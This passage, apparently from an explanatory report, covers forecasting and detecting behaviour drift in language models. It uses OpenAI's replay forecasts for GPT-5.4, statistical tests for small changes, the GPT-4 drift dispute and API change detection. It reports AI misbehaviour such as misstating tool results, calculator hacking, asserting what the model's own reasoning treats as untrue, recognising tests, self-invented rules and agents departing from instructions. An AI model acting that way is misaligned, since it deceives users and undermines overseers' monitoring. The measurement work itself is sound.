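| misstates or invents a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| helps with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| asks for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| encourages emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| presents as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

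The rates in the last three rows were forecast to fall, but they rose. The rate for calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent those in average traffic. Of the 13 comparable cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

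The other alternative was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. When change is gradual, assuming that rates stay the same gives a good forecast from one version to the next and fails only over many versions.

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance. The researchers did register a first set on 6 March, before the release, but on 20 April, after the release, they replaced it with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were still blind.

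To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation. It caused most of the large errors, and without that problem the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was that they generated replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, and they have since changed this.

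Agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased model should not act on live systems. To simulate about 120,000 runs of a programming agent by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool results and read-only access to online services. A third model, the judge, compared each simulated run with a real one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had tuned the imitator and the judge against each other for eight rounds, so a different judge might still detect differences.

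### Whether the models recognised the tests

A replay is misleading if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as tests. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests, such as exam questions and programming exercises.

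GPT-5.2 wrote the final replies in both the real and replayed conversations, so this comparison does not cover a new model continuing an old model's conversation. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 partly fill this gap. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 times in real use. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

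A switch between developers may be easier to notice. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models judging whether a conversation was a test rated Claude's conversations differently from those of GPT and Gemini models. The difference remained even after the judging model rewrote the last nine messages. The paper therefore recommends using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did.

Outsiders often can't follow this advice, because OpenAI and other companies usually cannot share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried substituting 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replay correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could use this to rank models roughly, but it is hardly precise enough to detect a small change.

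### How many cases a small change takes

The number of cases needed rises steeply as the change gets smaller. To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂ in two separate samples, an operator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases per version. The value 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

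Suppose the invented lender uses a language model that wrongly refuses 1.0% of applicants, and an update raises this to 1.2%. The lender needs about 42,700 cases per version to detect the change (7.85 × 0.02176 / 0.000004). If ten updates each add 0.2 percentage points, the rate reaches 3.0%. Detecting that change by comparing the tenth update with the original version takes only about 765 cases per version (7.85 × 0.0390 / 0.0004).

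A lender that tests 765 cases per version and compares each version only with the previous one would have less than a 7% chance of an alarm at the first update, barely more than the 5% chance if nothing had changed. It could approve all ten updates, correctly reporting each time that the difference was not significant, while wrongful refusals tripled. If it compared every version with a frozen baseline instead, the differences would add up. About 2,300 cases per version would then be enough to detect the change after five updates, when the rate of wrongful refusals had doubled.

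Replaying the same cases through both versions also helps, because a hard application is hard for both and only the cases where their decisions differ count. The table gives the number of cases for each approach.

| Comparison | Failure rates | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| with the previous version, separate samples | 1.0% and 1.2% | 42,700 |
| with the previous version, identical cases, all changes in one direction | 1.0% and 1.2% | 3,950 |
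| with the previous version, identical cases, another 1% of verdicts flip by chance | 1.0% and 1.2% | 23,500 |
| with the frozen baseline, separate samples | 1.0% and 3.0% | 765 |

In the second row, the update turns 0.2% of correct verdicts into failures and changes nothing else. Six changed verdicts in the same direction are enough for an alarm, because the probability that six coin tosses all agree is 3.1%. Five are not enough, because the probability for five tosses is 6.3%, which is too high. Among 3,950 cases, the lender can expect about eight changed verdicts and has an 80% chance of seeing at least six.

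The third row is more realistic for a language model, whose answers can vary between runs. If chance flips another 1% of verdicts, half in each direction, 0.7% of the cases newly fail and 0.5% newly pass. Among 23,500 cases, that is about 165 against 118. The lender has to detect a difference of 47 among 282 changed verdicts, most of which changed by chance. If the two verdicts on each case were unrelated, about 2.2% would differ and using identical cases would have no advantage. A deterministic mode can therefore be worthwhile here, since it may reduce the number of cases needed by more than it slows the model down.

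### False alarms and the upkeep of a baseline

If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the lender tracks 20 kinds of failure over ten updates, it runs 200 tests and can expect about ten false alarms. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may start to ignore real alarms.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each must meet a limit of 0.5%, and comparing 1.0% with 3.0% takes about 1,300 cases instead of 765. With 200 tests, it takes about 2,000. This is practical for a large accumulated change, but the same correction would more than double the already very high number of cases needed to detect a single small step.

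Comparisons with the same frozen baseline are also not independent of one another. If the original version happened to do unusually well on the chosen cases, every later version will look worse, and ten alarms may all have the same cause. The lender should confirm an alarm on a second set of old cases that it has not yet used.

The grader has to stay the same as well. If the lender stores the old verdicts and grades new answers with a hosted language model, an update to the grader can look like a change in the system under test. The lender can avoid this by also keeping the old answers and grading both sets with the same grader.

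### The study that made GPT-4 look worse

A large difference between replays can still mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

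All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answers "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answers "composite" (not prime) would have scored 0%, although neither can tell whether a number is prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) therefore tested 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task and only the habitual answer had changed.

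Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The confusion matrix for June supports the criticism, because GPT-4 answered "composite" for nearly every number. The paper gives this share as 99.7%, but its two components, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.

The March result of 84.0% is harder to reconcile with the criticism, since a version that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%. The choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composite numbers have a factor below 30. Many of these, such as the even number 16,450, are easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded all numbers with such small factors. The March version could evidently recognise many easy composite numbers but not the difficult ones, so the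 model lost some ability by June, though much less than the first figures suggested.

Part of the change was in how GPT-4 answered. Chen and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, and in March its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged four, because it just wrote yes or no. When they left out the request for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt), and point out that a different prompt may bring a lost behaviour back.

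Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to the programming task. Chen and colleagues counted code as a failure if it did not run exactly as GPT-4 had written it, and the June version often added text around the code. The added text would have been a real problem for a customer whose software ran the answers directly, but a person copying the code into an editor would hardly have noticed it. In a later talk, they asked whether such tests measure the model or only the prompt.

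A baseline of past applications can mislead in the same way. If the lender saved only applications that deserved approval, a model that began approving more applications would appear to improve. The baseline needs both applications that deserved approval and applications that deserved denial, and the lender should report wrong approvals and wrong denials separately. It also helps to run one comparison with the prompt's wording fixed and another with it varied.

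### Changes that providers do not announce

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had named and dated. A provider can also change what runs behind an unchanged name, for example by compressing the model's weights to save money. Replaying thousands of cases every day to detect such changes would be expensive for a customer, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect them.

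Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in return, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages. In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the model services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, supplied the probabilities.

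They then monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had asked four companies about earlier suspicions, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

The researchers monitored the services for a combined total of almost 43 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a 5% test would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They therefore reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. Each comparison was between the latest 24 readings and the 24 before them. This works for sudden changes, but a service that changed a little every day could drift a long way without an alarm, as the lender's model did over ten updates.

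A later method uses a frozen baseline and needs only the model's answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for short prompts on which a model's two top tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, such a prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, because of the same nondeterminism that makes ordinary replays harder. A tiny change in the model usually breaks the tie, so the change can be detected when only one of the tokens still appears.

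The researchers sent up to five such prompts, each 50 times at the start and three times a day afterwards. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same token three times in a row, so this result from one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of it happening with all five prompts on the same day is 0.1%.

Eight of the 53 services monitored for 23 days changed persistently. One change matches a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The other seven remain unconfirmed, though the researchers suspect a similar replacement in two of them. Neither method can show what changed or whether the answers got worse. Customers can best use them as an inexpensive way to decide when to run a full replay.

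### Which kinds of drift a replay can reach

Behaviour can also drift when the model stays the same. The table lists four sources of drift and what an operator must save to study each by replay.

| Source | Example at the lender | What the replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| model updates | a new version reads blank fields differently | a fixed set of old cases |
| changed users or inputs | a new web form makes tenure easier to skip | recent cases, and an old version that still runs |
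| accumulated memory | an agent's notes associate blank fields with refusals | copies of the memory from different dates |
| changed goals | managers tell the agent to decide faster | the full instructions for each case, and the old answers |

A fixed set of old cases reliably detects only the first source. To separate it from the second, the lender can run the old and new versions on both old and recent applications. Suppose this gives the following rates of wrongful refusal.

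| | January applications | October applications |
|---|---|---|
| January model | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| October model | 1.6% | 3.0% |

The rate in actual use has risen two percentage points, from 1.0% to 3.0%. On the frozen January cases, it has risen only 0.6 points, which is the effect of the model alone. The new applications alone account for 0.8 points. The remaining 0.6 points arise only when the new model handles the new applications, so a test that freezes either the cases or the model would miss them.

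What people ask can change considerably. Williams and colleagues measured weekly rates of misbehaviour while each model was in use, and in the typical category the rates varied more during one model's use than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so users did not cause all of this variation. Still, an operator who compares the week before an update with the week after could easily blame the model for a change in its users. The researchers concluded that the most recent conversations probably give the best forecasts. An operator therefore needs two collections, an old one that stays fixed and a recent one that it keeps renewing.

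Replaying old conversations cannot show how people will adapt to a new model, because the user's messages are already written. This may be one reason the forecast for emotional dependence was too low, since dependence develops over many exchanges and the replay generated only one reply. But the researchers report that simulating several replies brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments, so this explanation is uncertain.

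A lender can partly detect changes in goals by using past cases. If managers rewrite an agent's instructions, the lender can replay old cases with both the old and the new wording. If the managers' own standards have changed, the lender can grade the saved answers by the new standard, without running the model again, and see how many past decisions it would now reject.

### Agents that run for a long time

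Memory is the hardest source of drift to test, because most tests start with an empty memory. Suppose the lender's agent keeps notes between cases. After several refusals that happened to involve blank fields, it writes that applicants who leave fields blank are unreliable. It reads this note in every later case, refuses more of these applicants and counts the refusals as evidence for the note. A test that starts with an empty memory gives the same good result in October as in January. The lender has to replay the same applications twice, once with the notes from January and once with those from October. It can then delete individual notes to see which ones change the decisions.

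Something similar can happen within one long task, as with the rules that Claude made up for itself. Short tests underestimate the risk in such tasks even if the risk at each step is constant. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of departing from its instructions at each step, it will do so at least once in about 2% of runs with 20 steps and about 63% of runs with 1,000. The difference is larger if the risk grows as the run continues.

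OpenAI paused the internal use of a model for long tasks after several incidents, and turned the failures into tests. It argues that the tests should be as long as the runs in real use, and that a monitor should judge where a whole sequence of actions is leading as well as whether each action is allowed. OpenAI found that improvements on these tests went together with safer behaviour once the model was back in use. However, repeating long runs takes a lot of computation. At 1,000 steps per run, the 765 cases for the lender's frozen baseline alone would take 765,000 steps for each version.
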